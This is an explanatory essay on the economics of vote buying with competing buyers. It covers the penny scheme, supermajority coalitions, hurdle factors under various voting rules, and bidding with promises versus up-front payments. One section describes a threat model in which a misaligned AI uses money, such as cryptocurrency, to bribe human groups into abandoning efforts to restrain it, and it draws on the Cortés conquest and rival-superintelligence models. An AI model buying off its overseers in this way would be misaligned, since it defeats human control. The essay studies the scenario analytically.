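# Competing buyers of political support and the limits they place on a single briber

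## Why a second buyer matters when someone tries to buy a coalition

Vote buying is the exchange of money or favours for a vote, or more loosely for loyalty to one side. Economists and political scientists study it in legislatures, juries, shareholder meetings and general elections. Much of their work is about what it costs to get a group to decide something it would otherwise refuse, which depends heavily on the number of buyers. A *buyer* is anyone who offers money or favours for support, such as a lobby, a party, a firm, a state, or perhaps an AI system. A sole buyer only has to overcome the reluctance of the people it approaches, while a buyer with a rival also has to guard against the rival winning them back.

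### A committee of three

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) illustrates the problem with three neighbours who jointly own a green area. A developer wants to buy it cheaply and build houses on it, and the sale needs two votes out of three. Suppose each neighbour would lose 10 if the sale went through and the developer would gain 25. Without bribes, the neighbours vote no. The obvious way for the developer to win is to pay two of them slightly more than 10 each, about 20 in all. Those two form a *minimal winning coalition*, meaning that their votes are enough to win but would not be if either left. The developer's 25 is its *willingness to pay*, the most it would spend to win. Its *budget*, the most it is able to spend, may be larger or smaller.

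The developer can get the sale approved for much less than 20. It promises each neighbour a penny for a yes vote, plus a further 10 if her vote is decisive. If the other two split, her yes vote approves the sale, and she loses 10 but receives 10 and a penny. If the other two agree, her vote does not change the result, and voting yes earns her a penny. So each neighbour is better off voting yes whatever the others do. All three vote yes, no single vote is decisive, and the developer pays only three pennies while the neighbours lose 30 between them. This kind of offer works on a committee of any size under any voting rule short of unanimity, and talking beforehand does not help the members unless they can enforce an agreement. According to the published version, Dal Bó's *Bribing Voters* (2007), the key condition is that the buyer can reward decisive votes differently.

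Few real buyers could make an offer that intricate, but members who doubt that their vote will matter sell cheaply under simpler offers too. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, allowed only a flat payment for a yes vote. Each of three members has a private loss somewhere between 0 and 1, every value equally likely, and the buyer wants to be certain of winning. If it pays only two members, each knows that her vote is needed, so each must get the largest possible loss, and the bill is 2. Paying all three costs about 8/9. To see why, suppose that members accept only when their loss is below some cutoff v. A member at the cutoff is decisive with probability 2v(1 − v), so a yes costs her 2v²(1 − v) on average, which never exceeds 8/27. Offer each of the three slightly more than that and no such cutoff can hold: everyone accepts. A lone buyer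 may therefore prefer a *supermajority*, a coalition larger than the rule requires. (Groseclose and Snyder (1996), in *Buying Supermajorities*, reached supermajorities by another road, through a rival who moves last.)

In *Sequential Vote Buying*, Chen and Zápal (2021) found much the same when the buyer approaches members one at a time and pays only if the measure passes. If the buyer's gain exceeds the combined losses of the least-opposed members it needs, it can win for almost nothing, because each member it approaches knows the buyer could turn to someone else.

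Capture is not always cheap, though. Dal Bó put the cost of flat offers in the neighbours' case at the full 20, because he required yes to be each paid member's best vote whatever the others do. Public accountability also raises the price. If each neighbour also lost 4 in reputation by voting yes, the developer would have to pay 12 even under the penny scheme.

### What a rival can change

If a conservation group wants the land left alone, it can counter the penny scheme for almost nothing. It offers two neighbours two pennies each to vote no, and both are then better off voting no, whether or not their votes are decisive. The developer then has to bid against the group. Dal Bó noted that costless capture disappears once there is more than one buyer, although it can survive if entering the contest costs even a little, presumably because a challenger who expects to lose will not pay to take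 part.

Much lobbying is unopposed. Chen and Zápal cite Baumgartner and Leech, who found one-sided lobbying on about a fifth of the issues they examined, and Kim, who found that the median trade bill in the US Congress between 1999 and 2014 drew a single lobby.

People who say that competition from a rival buyer protects a committee may mean that it makes winning more expensive, that it changes which side wins, or that it increases what the members receive. Any of these can happen without the other two. In the benchmark case, the developer makes flat offers without a rival, spends 20 and wins, and the neighbours receive 20.

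Suppose the conservation group would give at most 4 to save the green area, and the developer pays it 4 to stay out. The developer still wins, but it now spends 24, while the neighbours still receive 20. Spending on lawyers or publicity to cancel out a rival's spending would also raise the price of winning without giving anything to the people whose votes are at stake.

Suppose instead that the group gives its 4 to the third neighbour to secure her no vote, mistakenly hoping that one of the other two will also vote no. This is an *up-front payment*, owed for her vote whatever the outcome. The developer never needed her vote, so it still spends 20 and wins, but the neighbours now collect 24 in total. The group would have kept its money if it had been certain of losing.

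*Vote Buying* (Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky, 2008) gives an example in which a rival changes the winner without raising the amount spent. Two parties, X and Y, bid in whole units for the votes of a three-member committee. The first two members prefer X, by 3.1 and 2.1, and the third prefers Y by 5.1. Winning is worth 2.2 to X and 4.2 to Y. Both parties make *outcome-contingent promises*, which are rewards that a party pays only if it wins. If X promised nothing, Y would promise the second member 3 and win. But when X competes, it can match Y's offer of 3 by promising her only 1, because she already prefers X. Y then raises its promise to 4, and X raises its own to 2. Y would now have to promise 5, which is more than winning is worth to it, so it gives up and X pays 2. If Y foresees this and promises nothing, X wins without paying anything. Either way, competition from X reverses the result,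 and the second member receives less than the 3 that Y would have paid her without a rival.

With the same numbers but up-front payments, the rival makes no difference. Y bids 1 per vote, buys two votes and wins, paying the same total of 2 as it would without a rival. X could afford 1 per vote but not 2, while Y could afford 2 per vote. X stays out because if it bid and lost, it would still have to pay for the one vote it collected. This version assumes that members sell to the higher bidder, each treating her own vote as too unlikely to decide the outcome. Dekel and colleagues defend that assumption for large elections, but in a committee of three it is made for convenience.

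### Assembling a majority and breaking a coalition

The developer had to collect votes, but often a buyer wants to break up a group that has already agreed on something, such as a strike or an alliance. The buyer then needs a *blocking coalition*, a set of members large enough to stop a measure or break the agreement. In a committee of nine, a blocking coalition takes five members if a measure needs five votes to pass, three if it needs seven, and one if it needs all nine.

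A unanimity rule makes a coalition expensive to assemble but cheap to break. The penny scheme fails under unanimity because the developer needs every neighbour's consent. It must compensate all three in full, and 30 is more than the sale is worth to it. If the neighbours are instead suing the developer, each expects to gain 10, and the suit goes ahead only if all three sign, the developer can stop the suit by paying one of them a little over 10.

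Buying a supermajority is easily confused with buying enough members to block a decision. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2019) opened *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* with Jimmy Hoffa, the American union leader who walked free from a trial in 1962 and later went to prison for jury tampering. According to a former associate, Hoffa tried to reach as many jurors as possible, one of them accepted a promise of help with a promotion as sufficient payment, and the offers continued even after another juror had reported one. Louis-Sidois and Musolff read this as a supermajority bought cheaply and in the open, but it fits an attempt to block a conviction at least as well. An American federal jury convicts only if every juror agrees, so one bought juror was enough, and Hoffa may have approached the others as insurance.

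When someone tries to break a coalition, the rival buyer is a defender who pays members to stay. Suppose the developer would spend up to 16 to kill the suit and a charity wants to keep it alive. Each neighbour already has 10 at stake, so the charity must add 6 to keep her from accepting an offer of 16. If the charity has to commit first, it must protect all three neighbours, because the developer will approach any it leaves out. That costs 18, which is more than the developer would spend, and with ten plaintiffs it would cost 60. If the charity can wait until the developer has made a last offer to one neighbour, it needs only 6. So a defender can be richer than the attacker and still lose, and the order of offers may matter as much as the size of the budgets.

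### Why the question arises for AI

In larger conflicts, coalition members are often groups rather than individuals, and a *pivotal group* is one whose choice of side decides the outcome. Some people who worry about advanced AI think a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, could try to bribe pivotal groups. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) points out that money makes nearly any goal easier to reach, and that an AI agent with access to cryptocurrency could raise capital and hire people to act for it in the physical world. If humans worked together to restrain such a system, it might pay some of them to stop.

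The usual historical analogy is Hernán Cortés's conquest of the Aztec Empire. AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* recounts how he landed in Yucatán in 1519 with about 500 men, set out to conquer an empire of several million, and gained local allies who resented Aztec rule. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* also includes the conquest among its analogies for superintelligence. The conquest is good evidence that a small outsider can exploit existing divisions, but much weaker evidence about bidding, because the allies had their own grievances and did not simply join whoever paid most.

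Rival bids are one proposed limit on what an AI could do by buying a coalition. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines several superintelligent systems, each strong enough to take whatever it likes from the humans in its own area but not from the other systems. A system that seizes everything today drives its humans to a rival, so a patient system takes less. With illustrative payoffs of 10 for seizing everything once, 6 per period for taking moderately and 2 per period after people have left, taking moderately is the better choice if the system values the next period at least half as much as the present one. Rivalry lowers the rate of theft, but humans still lose something every period.

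Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, accepts that competition among AIs for human partners raises the human share of resources, but argues that this share cannot exceed the fraction of an AI's output that depends on human cooperation. If an AI that cares nothing for humans could produce 90 per cent as much without them, bidding could get them at most a tenth of the resources. A second buyer also does little for a group that is easy to replace, because identical human groups that can supply what the AI needs undercut one another until each receives only what it would have had with no deal.

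Thompson and Mohseni both have rival AIs in mind, and humans who supply labour or goods rather than votes. Governments and firms could also bid if their budgets were large enough.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models are the best tool for isolating the effects of rivalry, because only in a model can the same committee face one buyer and then two with nothing else changed. Their weakness is that the results can depend on details such as the form of payment, which changes the winning side in the example from Dekel and colleagues. In laboratory experiments, researchers set the value of winning for each buyer and the order of moves, and can then test whether real people bid as the models predict, though only for small sums.

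Records from lobbying, party switching and elections involve real stakes, but they mostly lack the offers that nobody accepted, and they are easy to misread. Dal Bó cites American data in which the political benefits to certain interest groups were worth around 10,000 times what the groups spent. A lone buyer exploiting members who do not feel decisive would produce a ratio like that, but so would a buyer whose rival anticipated the bidding and chose not to compete. Chen and Zápal also warn that a low price for votes does not mean that opposition was weak. Takeover contests are more informative because rival bidders for a listed company usually have to announce their prices, so the losing offers are recorded too. Rivalry between states falls in between, since a switch of diplomatic recognition is public but the aid or favours that secured it may not be.

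## Theory: two rival buyers who each make one round of offers

In the neighbours' lawsuit, the charity had to spend 18 if it committed first but only 6 if it could wait for the developer's last offer. Groseclose and Snyder built the standard model of a buyer who has to go first. It gives the smallest winning sum when a rival can see every offer and reply once, and it predicts how many people the buyer will pay.

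### Players, order of moves and backward reasoning

A legislature has to choose between a bill and the status quo. One buyer, the supporter, wants the bill to pass, and another, the opponent, wants it to fail. The supporter moves first and offers individual legislators money for a yes vote. The opponent sees those offers and then makes its own for no votes. Neither buyer can make further offers. The legislators vote openly, and each buyer pays the members who voted its way, whichever side won. Both buyers know what each legislator thinks of the bill and how much the other buyer would spend.

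These legislators care how they vote, not whether the bill passes. A member who dislikes the bill by 8 wants at least 8 for a yes vote even if she is sure it will pass without her, perhaps because her constituents will see how she voted. The penny scheme would not work on her, because she only compares the two offers and allows for her own preference.

The outcome can be found by working backward from the vote. Once both buyers have made their offers, every vote is predictable, so the opponent can work out the cheapest group of legislators whose no votes would stop the bill. It buys that group if the cost is below its willingness to pay. The supporter foresees this, so it has to make every such group too expensive for the opponent. If it can do that for less than the bill is worth to it, it makes the offers and the opponent spends nothing. If it cannot, it offers nothing, because it would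 lose anyway. The opponent has a *second-mover advantage* because it sees the supporter's final offers before making its own, and can concentrate its money on any such group it can still afford.

The form of payment changed the winner in the example from Dekel and colleagues. Le Breton and Zaporozhets (2008) point out in *Sequential Legislative Lobbying under Political Certainty* that it makes no difference here, because each buyer moves only once.

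### Why 101 votes can cost less than 51

Suppose a legislature has 101 members who have no view on a bill, 51 votes are needed to pass it, and an opponent would spend up to 100 to stop it. If the supporter buys a bare majority of 51, the other 50 will vote no for a penny each. The opponent then needs only one more vote and could spend its whole 100 on it. Because the opponent might choose any of the 51, the supporter has to offer each of them 100, for a total of 5,100.

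If the supporter buys 52 members, the opponent has to win back two of them. The supporter then needs to offer each member only 50, and the total falls to 2,600. In general, if the supporter buys k members, the opponent has to win back k − 50 of them, so the supporter must offer each member 100/(k − 50) and spend a total of 100k/(k − 50). That total falls as k rises, so buying the whole chamber is cheapest, at about 198.

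Members who dislike the bill limit this. If each also needs 8 to overcome her dislike, every extra member adds 8 to the cost, while the saving on the others shrinks. The cheapest coalition then has 75 members, each paid 12.

| Members bought | Members the opponent must win back | Offer to each, no dislike | Total, no dislike | Total, dislike of 8 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1 | 100 | 5,100 | 5,508 |
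| 60 | 10 | 10 | 600 | 1,080 |
| 75 | 25 | 4 | 300 | 900 |
| 90 | 40 | 2.50 | 225 | 945 |
| 101 | 51 | 1.96 | 198 | 1,006 |

The supporter loses little by overestimating how many people to pay. Paying all 101 costs only 12 per cent more than paying the ideal 75, while paying a bare majority costs about six times as much as paying 75.

The last column also shows how the rival affects members' income. With no opponent, the supporter could buy 51 votes at 8 each and win for 408, which would only just compensate the members who sold. With an opponent, it has to spend 900, and the 75 members it pays each come out 4 ahead. But if the bill is worth only 600 to the supporter, the threat of a counter-offer makes it give up, so the bill fails and nobody receives any money. A rival can therefore enrich the legislature or protect the status quo without spending anything.

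### Levelling offers

In the 75-member coalition, each member costs the opponent 4 to win back, on top of her own dislike of the bill. Groseclose and Snyder found that the supporter should always use *levelling offers*, which make every bought member equally expensive for the opponent to win back. Fehrler and Schneider (2019), in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, describe this as leaving no "soft spots".

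Uneven offers are easier to defeat. Suppose the 75 members have no view of their own, and the supporter offers 37 of them 5 each and the other 38 members 3 each. It spends 299, almost exactly what the level offers cost. The opponent stops the bill by winning back 25 of the cheaper members for a little over 75, so the extra money offered to the 37 gives the supporter no protection.

When members differ in their views, making each one equally expensive for the rival to win back requires unequal payments. If that cost is set at 4, a member who dislikes the bill by 8 receives 12, one who dislikes it by 1 receives 5, and one who likes it by 3 receives 1. Anyone who likes it by 4 or more receives nothing, because she would already cost the rival at least 4. The coalition members who most dislike the bill are therefore paid the most, and a mild supporter may still be paid something so that she does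 not become the cheapest to win back.

### Flooded coalitions and Banks's correction

One of the original results turned out to depend on whether the supporter pays everyone in its coalition. In a *flooded coalition* the supporter pays every member, as in all the examples in the table, while in a nonflooded one some members like the bill enough that they need no payment.

In *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, Banks (2000) reworked the model for a finite number of legislators. He derived the exact conditions under which the cheapest coalition is a bare majority and those under which it is the whole chamber. He also showed that a condition Groseclose and Snyder had thought necessary for a bare majority is not necessary.

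Groseclose and Snyder (2000), in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*, accepted Banks's counterexample and repaired the proposition by adding the assumption that the winning buyer's coalition is nonflooded. The repaired proposition therefore does not apply to a legislature like the one above, where the supporter has no free votes. They also argued that Banks's first result supports their larger claim that bare majorities should be rare when buyers compete.

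The worked case supports them for a large chamber, where buying a bare majority would be unusual. If all 101 members dislike the bill equally and the opponent would spend 100, buying 51 members is cheapest only if the dislike is at least 2,500 per member, or 25 times what the opponent would spend on the whole contest. Paying all 101 is cheapest if the dislike is below about 2. Buying a bare majority is fairly ordinary in a small committee, though. With three members, buying two is cheapest once each dislikes the bill by 50, half of what the opponent would spend.

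### The hurdle factor

When members have no views of their own, the cost of winning is a fixed multiple of what the second mover would spend. This multiple, called the *hurdle factor*, depends only on the voting rule. Le Breton, Sudhölter and Zaporozhets (2012), in *Sequential legislative lobbying*, take the term from Myerson and Diermeier (1999), in *Bicameralism and Its Consequences for the Internal Organization of Legislatures*.

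Suppose a bill needs k of N votes. Any N − k + 1 members can block it, because only k − 1 others remain to vote yes. The supporter moves first and must pay members enough that even the cheapest blocking coalition would cost the opponent at least W, the most it is willing to pay. The members of that coalition then cost at least W/(N − k + 1) on average, and each remaining member costs no less than that. The supporter must therefore spend at least N × W/(N − k + 1). Paying every member W/(N − k + 1) achieves this minimum, which is W multiplied by the hurdle factor, N/(N − k + 1).

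When the order is reversed, the opponent of the bill moves first and the supporter replies. The supporter needs k votes, so the opponent must make sure that even the cheapest k members cost the supporter W. By the same argument, the opponent must spend N/k times W.

| Rule, 101 members | Yes votes needed | No votes that block | Hurdle factor for a supporter moving first | Hurdle factor for an opponent moving first |
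|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 51 | 51 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| Two thirds | 68 | 34 | 2.97 | 1.49 |
| Three quarters | 76 | 26 | 3.88 | 1.33 |
| Nine tenths | 91 | 11 | 9.18 | 1.11 |
| Unanimity | 101 | 1 | 101 | 1 |

Under majority rule, passing a proposal and blocking it are equally hard, and a buyer who goes first needs about twice its rival's resources to win. Under unanimity, a buyer can guarantee a block by paying a single member as much as its rival has to spend.

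The same numbers apply to a coalition under attack if its defender has to commit first, as the supporter does. With the same members at the same prices, a coalition that can lose some members is much cheaper to defend than one that needs them all. If the coalition of 101 falls apart when any member leaves, the defender needs 101 times what the attacker would spend. If it can survive with 68 members, the defender needs only about three times what the attacker would spend.

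Under majority rule, a supporter with 150 facing an opponent with 100 makes no offers and loses. Le Breton and colleagues also conclude that payments should be rarer but larger when the hurdle factor is high, which is a problem for anyone counting lobbying money.

Part of the second mover's advantage comes from its freedom to pay some members more than others. Le Breton and colleagues also analysed the case where each buyer must offer the same amount to everyone it pays. In the 101-member case, the supporter can then offer 51 members 100/51 each, about 1.96. To win, the opponent needs one of these members and all 50 unpaid ones. It must offer all 51 the same amount, so outbidding the supporter for the one paid member would bring its total cost above 100. The hurdle factor therefore falls from 1.98 to 1. This result assumes that unpaid members side with the supporter when nobody offers them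 anything, so the opponent has to pay for their votes. Under unanimity the restriction changes nothing, because the opponent needs only one member.

### When members care about the result

It is convenient to assume that a legislator cares only about her own vote, and this assumption fits a public roll call better than a decision that would change her own life. Le Breton and colleagues instead assumed that legislators care about the outcome, which made the supporter's task harder.

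Suppose a committee of three decides a bill by majority rule, each member values voting yes at 50, and an opponent would spend up to 100 to stop the bill. The opponent has to buy two members at a little over 50 each, which comes to more than 100, so the supporter wins without paying.

Suppose instead that each member gains 50 if the bill passes, regardless of how she votes. The opponent can offer all three a small sum to vote no. As in the penny scheme, no single vote is then decisive, so nobody has a reason to turn the money down. To prevent this, the supporter must make offers that add up to 100, even though everyone on the committee wants the bill.

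The members could avoid the trap if two of them coordinated on voting yes, since each of the two would then be decisive. Le Breton and colleagues assume the worst case for the supporter, which is that they fail to coordinate. A buyer who relies on its coalition's shared interests therefore has to consider whether the members can trust one another to act on them. If they can't, their loyalty to the common cause may save the buyer less money than a personal dislike of being seen to defect.

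### Members with unequal votes

In most real voting bodies, some votes matter more than others. Le Breton and colleagues use the United Nations Security Council as an example, without suggesting that lobbies bribe its members. Leaving abstentions aside, a resolution needs nine of 15 votes, including those of all five permanent members.

A supporter who moves first must offer each of the five permanent members as much as the opponent is willing to spend in total, because any one of them can stop the resolution. The ten other members can block it only if seven of them vote no, so each needs a seventh of that amount. The permanent members add 5 to the hurdle factor and the others add about 1.43, for a total of 6.43. An opponent who moves first has a hurdle factor of only 1. It can divide a sum equal to the supporter's total willingness to pay among the five permanent members, because the supporter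 would have to win back all of them.

Changing the voting rule shifts cost from one side to the other. If a resolution needed nine votes including any three permanent members, the factor for blocking would rise to 1.67, and by the same arithmetic the factor for passing would be about 3.1. Extending the veto to six new permanent members, as African states have proposed, would raise the factor for passing to 12.25 if the enlarged council had 26 members and required 15 votes.

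A member's price in these calculations depends on the cheapest group, including her, with which a rival could win the vote. Le Breton and colleagues found that these prices have little to do with the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices, two standard measures of how often a member's vote is decisive.

### Two chambers and vetoes

When a measure must pass several bodies, the opponent needs to win in only one. A supporter moving first must therefore make each body safe separately, so the hurdle factors are summed. Two chambers of 101 members under majority rule and a president whose veto nobody can override give 1.98 + 1.98 + 1, or nearly 5. An opponent who moves first needs to secure just one body and will choose the cheapest, which here is the president, at a factor of 1.

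Le Breton and colleagues apply this to a plan for amending Canada's constitution that came out of a conference in Victoria in 1971. An amendment would have needed the consent of three groups of provinces:

- Ontario and Quebec both had to agree, which gives a factor of 2.
- Two of the four Atlantic provinces had to agree. Three could block, so each needs a third of the opponent's willingness to pay, for a factor of 4/3.
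- In the west, either British Columbia and one prairie province or all three prairie provinces had to agree. British Columbia needs two thirds and each prairie province one third, for a factor of 5/3.

The total is 5, while a blocker moving first faces a factor of 1. In 1982 Canada adopted a different formula, which requires the approval of two thirds of the provinces, together containing at least half the population. The factor for passing an amendment under this formula is 3. A supporter can reach it by offering Ontario three quarters of the opponent's willingness to pay and each of the other nine provinces a quarter.

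Legislators who expect to collect these payments may also want to choose their own rules. Diermeier and Myerson found that a second chamber or a presidential veto encourages a chamber to create internal veto players or supermajority rules, while a single chamber does better by giving power to a leader. In an earlier working paper, *Lobbying and Incentives for Legislative Organization* (1995), they gave a prime minister and a party leader as examples.

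Suppose, for example, that each buyer's willingness to pay is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Let s be the chamber's own hurdle factor and r the combined factor of all the other bodies. The supporter goes ahead only if its willingness to pay is at least (s + r) times the opponent's. If it does, the chamber receives s times the opponent's willingness to pay. The chamber's expected income is therefore s/(6(s + r)²).

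With no other bodies, r is 0 and the expression becomes 1/(6s). A higher hurdle only drives buyers away, so the chamber should choose the lowest possible factor, 1, by letting one person decide. With other bodies in place, the expression is largest when s equals r. A chamber that faces another chamber under majority rule and a president would want a factor of about 3, roughly a two-thirds rule. Raising its hurdle still drives some buyers away, but the other bodies now bear part of that loss. If both chambers reason this way, each has a motive to raise its hurdle again after the other does.

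It seems unlikely that many chambers chose their rules to maximise bribes, but the argument may hold in a weaker form, with campaign help or favours for a member's district in place of cash. The prediction also depends on whom legislators face. *Corruption and Bicameral Reforms* (Facchini and Testa, 2016) studies lawmakers who face a lobby and the electorate, with a hard deadline for the decision. In that setting, a second chamber might weaken the lawmakers' bargaining power. The model has one lobby and voters rather than two rival buyers, so it does not contradict the sum of hurdle factors, but it is a reason not to assume that every additional chamber benefits the legislators whose votes a buyer wants.

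### Does anyone really get the last word?

All of these multiples depend on one buyer moving last. According to Fehrler and Schneider, Grossman and Helpman called this imposed sequence artificial in their 2001 book *Special Interest Politics* and asked what would stop the second group from approaching legislators at the same time as the first.

In their original article, which Fehrler and Schneider also summarise, Groseclose and Snyder argue that a new bill has to beat the status quo, so its supporters must first assemble a coalition, and the defenders of the status quo can wait to see that coalition before attacking it. If the coalition has to hold together over several sessions, opponents get repeated chances to break it.

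How much the order of offers matters depends on the voting rule. Under majority rule with 101 members, a supporter who moves first needs 1.98 times its opponent's willingness to pay to win, while one who moves last needs only a little more than half of it. Outside that range the order makes no difference, so a buyer with three times its rival's resources wins either way. The range is about 0.67 to 2.97 under a two-thirds rule. Under unanimity it is 1 to 101, so the outcome depends almost entirely on who can make the final offer.

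The defence works best for something that must survive repeated attack, such as an alliance, a long strike or a law that a later session could repeal, because an attacker can choose its moment and may need to succeed only once. The defence is less convincing for a single vote on a known date with both buyers present. Even in a long contest, a supporter that is still present can often raise its offers after an attack, and then the opponent does not make the last offer.

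If the buyers make their offers simultaneously, the contest resembles a Colonel Blotto game, in which two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields without seeing each other's choices. The second mover's advantage disappears, and buyers with similar budgets try to be unpredictable. Fehrler and Schneider tested both sequential and simultaneous offers in the laboratory. Many of the model's predictions about coalition size still held when offers were simultaneous, though the model predicted behaviour less well.

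Le Breton and Zaporozhets suggest treating the hurdle factor as a measure of how unequal two budgets must be before a simultaneous contest has a settled outcome, which avoids much of the dispute. A set of offers that is safe against every reply is also safe against a rival who has not seen it. So a buyer with at least the hurdle factor times its rival's budget can guarantee a win whether the rival moves second or at the same time. A buyer with less can still win, but only if the rival fails to exploit the weak points in its coalition or the buyer gets a chance to answer the rival's offers with new ones.

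## Theory: rival buyers who can answer each other's offers

The hurdle factor of about 2 under majority rule applies to a buyer who must commit first and cannot respond to its rival's offer. Dekel and colleagues dropped this restriction. In their models, two buyers take turns, each sees every earlier offer, and neither can lower or withdraw an offer. Bidding ends when each buyer has had a turn without changing who would win, which in practice means the losing buyer has declined to respond. The order of moves then makes almost no difference, but it matters whether the loser still has to pay.

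### Promises that only the winner has to keep

Suppose two parties, X and Y, compete for 101 voters, 55 of whom lean towards X. Y needs five of those 55 to reach a majority of 51, and the five least committed each lean towards X by 4. Y must therefore promise them about 20 in total just to offset their preference for X. Winning is worth 60 to X and 100 to Y, and both make promises that depend on the outcome.

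Y first promises each of the five slightly more than 4. X wins one of them back with a small promise, Y raises its own promises, and they continue like this, with Y's total about 20 above X's. X gives up when its total reaches 60, so Y wins and owes about 80. If winning were worth only 70 to Y, Y would give up first and X would win, owing about 50.

In general, the winner pays roughly what winning was worth to the loser, plus or minus the cost of overcoming the voters' leanings. All the money goes to voters near the middle, because neither party needs to pay strong supporters or try to convert strong opponents. The parties may bid for one such voter or spread the same total over several.

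This resembles an English auction, in which the price rises until all bidders but one have dropped out. A bidder who drops out pays nothing, so it can safely keep bidding up to its limit. Without competition from X, Y would have won for about 20. Here the rival quadruples the price and the voters keep the money, which is the effect people usually expect competition to have.

### Up-front payments and the rival who stays away

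Rivalry may not benefit voters when the parties pay up front. In the version for large elections, each party announces a price and offers to buy up to 51 votes at that price. Voters try to sell to the higher bidder, and those it turns away sell to the other party.

Suppose X offers 1 per vote and Y offers 1.01. Y buys 51 votes for 51.51 and wins, while X has to pay 50 for 50 useless votes. X could raise its price, but only to 60/51, or about 1.18 per vote, while Y can go up to 1.96. If X can foresee this, it does not bid. Y then needs to offer only a penny per vote to win, for a total of 51 pennies.

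Y would still win for 51 pennies if victory were worth only 70 to it, although X would have won if the buyers had used promises instead of up-front payments. As in the three-member committee, the form of payment decides the winner, and here up-front payment also cuts the voters' income from about 50 to almost nothing. The voters' leanings now matter only for breaking ties.

Votes can stay cheap even when there is a second buyer. If both buyers know which of them is stronger and even the loser has to pay, the weaker one has no reason to take part, and the stronger one pays hardly more than it would without a rival. An observer would see a single buyer and very low prices.

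The contest is close to an all-pay auction, in which losers also pay their bids. The winner pays for 51 votes and the loser for only 50, but the incentive is the same. A buyer who expects to lose can keep making promises at no cost, but it risks money with every up-front offer.

Neither up-front payments nor promises ensure that the outcome most valuable to everyone involved wins. With up-front payments, Y wins even if the voters strongly prefer X, because only the parties' own stakes affect the outcome. With promises, the only voters whose leanings affect the outcome are those near the middle.

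Dekel and colleagues find some historical support in Anderson and Tollison, who argued that vote buying in Britain and the United States before the secret ballot involved small sums, and that ending it contributed to the growth of social spending. They also point out that shares with voting rights usually cost about the same as shares without them. This evidence fits the model, but a lone buyer could produce the same low prices.

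### How a larger budget can beat a larger willingness to pay

The weaker buyer gives up because the stronger buyer can raise its offer by a large amount at once. Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky studied this with two bidders and a single prize in *Jump Bidding and Budget Constraints in All-Pay Auctions and Wars of Attrition* (2006). They acknowledge that Leininger had published very similar results in 1991.

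When bids can rise only one small step at a time and neither bidder has a budget limit, the bidder who values the prize less can win if both sides expect it to hold out longer. When large jumps are possible, the bidder who values the prize more can raise its bid to a level its rival would not want to match. The rival therefore drops out at once, before any jump is made.

In the election model, if a party's budget is smaller than its willingness to pay, the calculation uses the budget instead. In an all-pay contest, a budget can matter even when it exceeds willingness to pay. Bidders cannot recover money they have already bid, so at each turn they consider only whether the additional spending is worthwhile, and their total spending could end up above the value of the prize.

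Dekel and colleagues give an example in which the prize is worth 10.5 to the first bidder and 13.5 to the second, while their budgets are 20 and 15. Suppose the first bidder opens with 6. The second would not raise its bid above 13, since the prize is worth only 13.5 to it. The first bidder could then add 10, which is less than the prize is worth to the first bidder, and reach 16, which exceeds the second bidder's budget. The second bidder foresees this and drops out, so the bidder who values the prize less wins. If the second bidder had moved first, it could have won by opening with 11.

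When bids can rise only in small steps and at least one bidder has a limited budget, the bidder with the larger budget wins, regardless of how much each values winning. A rich buyer with a modest interest in the outcome can therefore deter a poorer one with more at stake, if both know the budgets. In the step-by-step version, the richer buyer does not have to spend much.

The effect of budgets on the comparison between promises and up-front payments is less clear. A party can fund promised tax cuts or benefits with the government revenue it controls after winning, but it has to find money for up-front payments before the election. Dekel and colleagues therefore caution that the same budget may not apply to both.

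### What changes when resources are uncertain

The analysis so far assumes that each buyer knows exactly what winning is worth to the other. When buyers compete with promises, one who is sure to lose may then make no offer, and the winner might pay nothing. If the buyers are slightly unsure of each other's values, both have a reason to keep bidding up to their limits, because the other might drop out first. Dekel and colleagues regard this as the natural outcome, in which the winner pays roughly the loser's value.

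Slight uncertainty has less effect on up-front payments. If each buyer is nearly sure of the other's value, there is still an equilibrium in which the stronger buyer wins for almost nothing with high probability.

More uncertainty can raise payments considerably. Suppose two bidders compete for a single prize, and its value to each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Each knows only its own value. In an equilibrium that Dekel and colleagues describe, the first bidder opens with a bid that reveals its value, v. Here that bid is v²/200, so a bidder with a value of 80 opens with 32. The second bidder drops out if it values the prize at less than 80. Otherwise it bids 80, and the first bidder drops out and loses its 32.

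The bidder with the higher value always wins, and the two bidders together pay 33 on average. That equals the average lower value, which is also what the winner would pay on average in an English auction. If both bidders knew both values, they would usually pay almost nothing. Other equilibria may exist. The calculation covers one prize rather than many votes, but Dekel and colleagues think a similar equilibrium very likely exists with more voters.

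People who sell their votes for up-front payments therefore have a reason to want buyers who are unsure which buyer is stronger. The sellers may receive more money when a rival buyer's resources are hidden than when an equally rich rival's accounts are public.

### Bidding for individual legislators

A uniform price makes more sense in a mass election than in a legislature, where lobbyists can approach members separately and members may care how they vote. In a companion paper from 2009, Dekel and colleagues studied two lobbyists who make up-front offers to individual legislators. A lobbyist pays only the members who vote its way, so when its rival outbids it for one member, it can use that money for offers to others.

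Suppose three legislators have no view on a bill, two votes decide it, and the lobbyists have budgets of 100 and 80. The poorer lobbyist can offer at most 40 to each of two members. This is the *shadow price* of a vote, above which the poorer lobbyist can't afford a majority. The richer lobbyist can always win by paying slightly more than 40 each for any two votes.

If both lobbyists kept bidding to the end, the richer one would hold two votes and the poorer one would hold the third, each at a price of about 40. The members would collect about 120, and the poorer lobbyist would have spent about 40 and lost. The poorer lobbyist therefore has a strong reason to stay out, and if it does, the richer one pays almost nothing. In the one-round model, the richer lobbyist would have needed 120 to win if it moved first, more than the 100 it had.

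Now suppose each legislator favours the poorer lobbyist's side by some amount u. The richer lobbyist must offer 40 + u for each of two votes, or 80 + 2u in total. It can still win if u is below 10, but above that the poorer lobbyist has the advantage. Offsetting a budget gap of 20 therefore takes leanings that total 30 across the three legislators.

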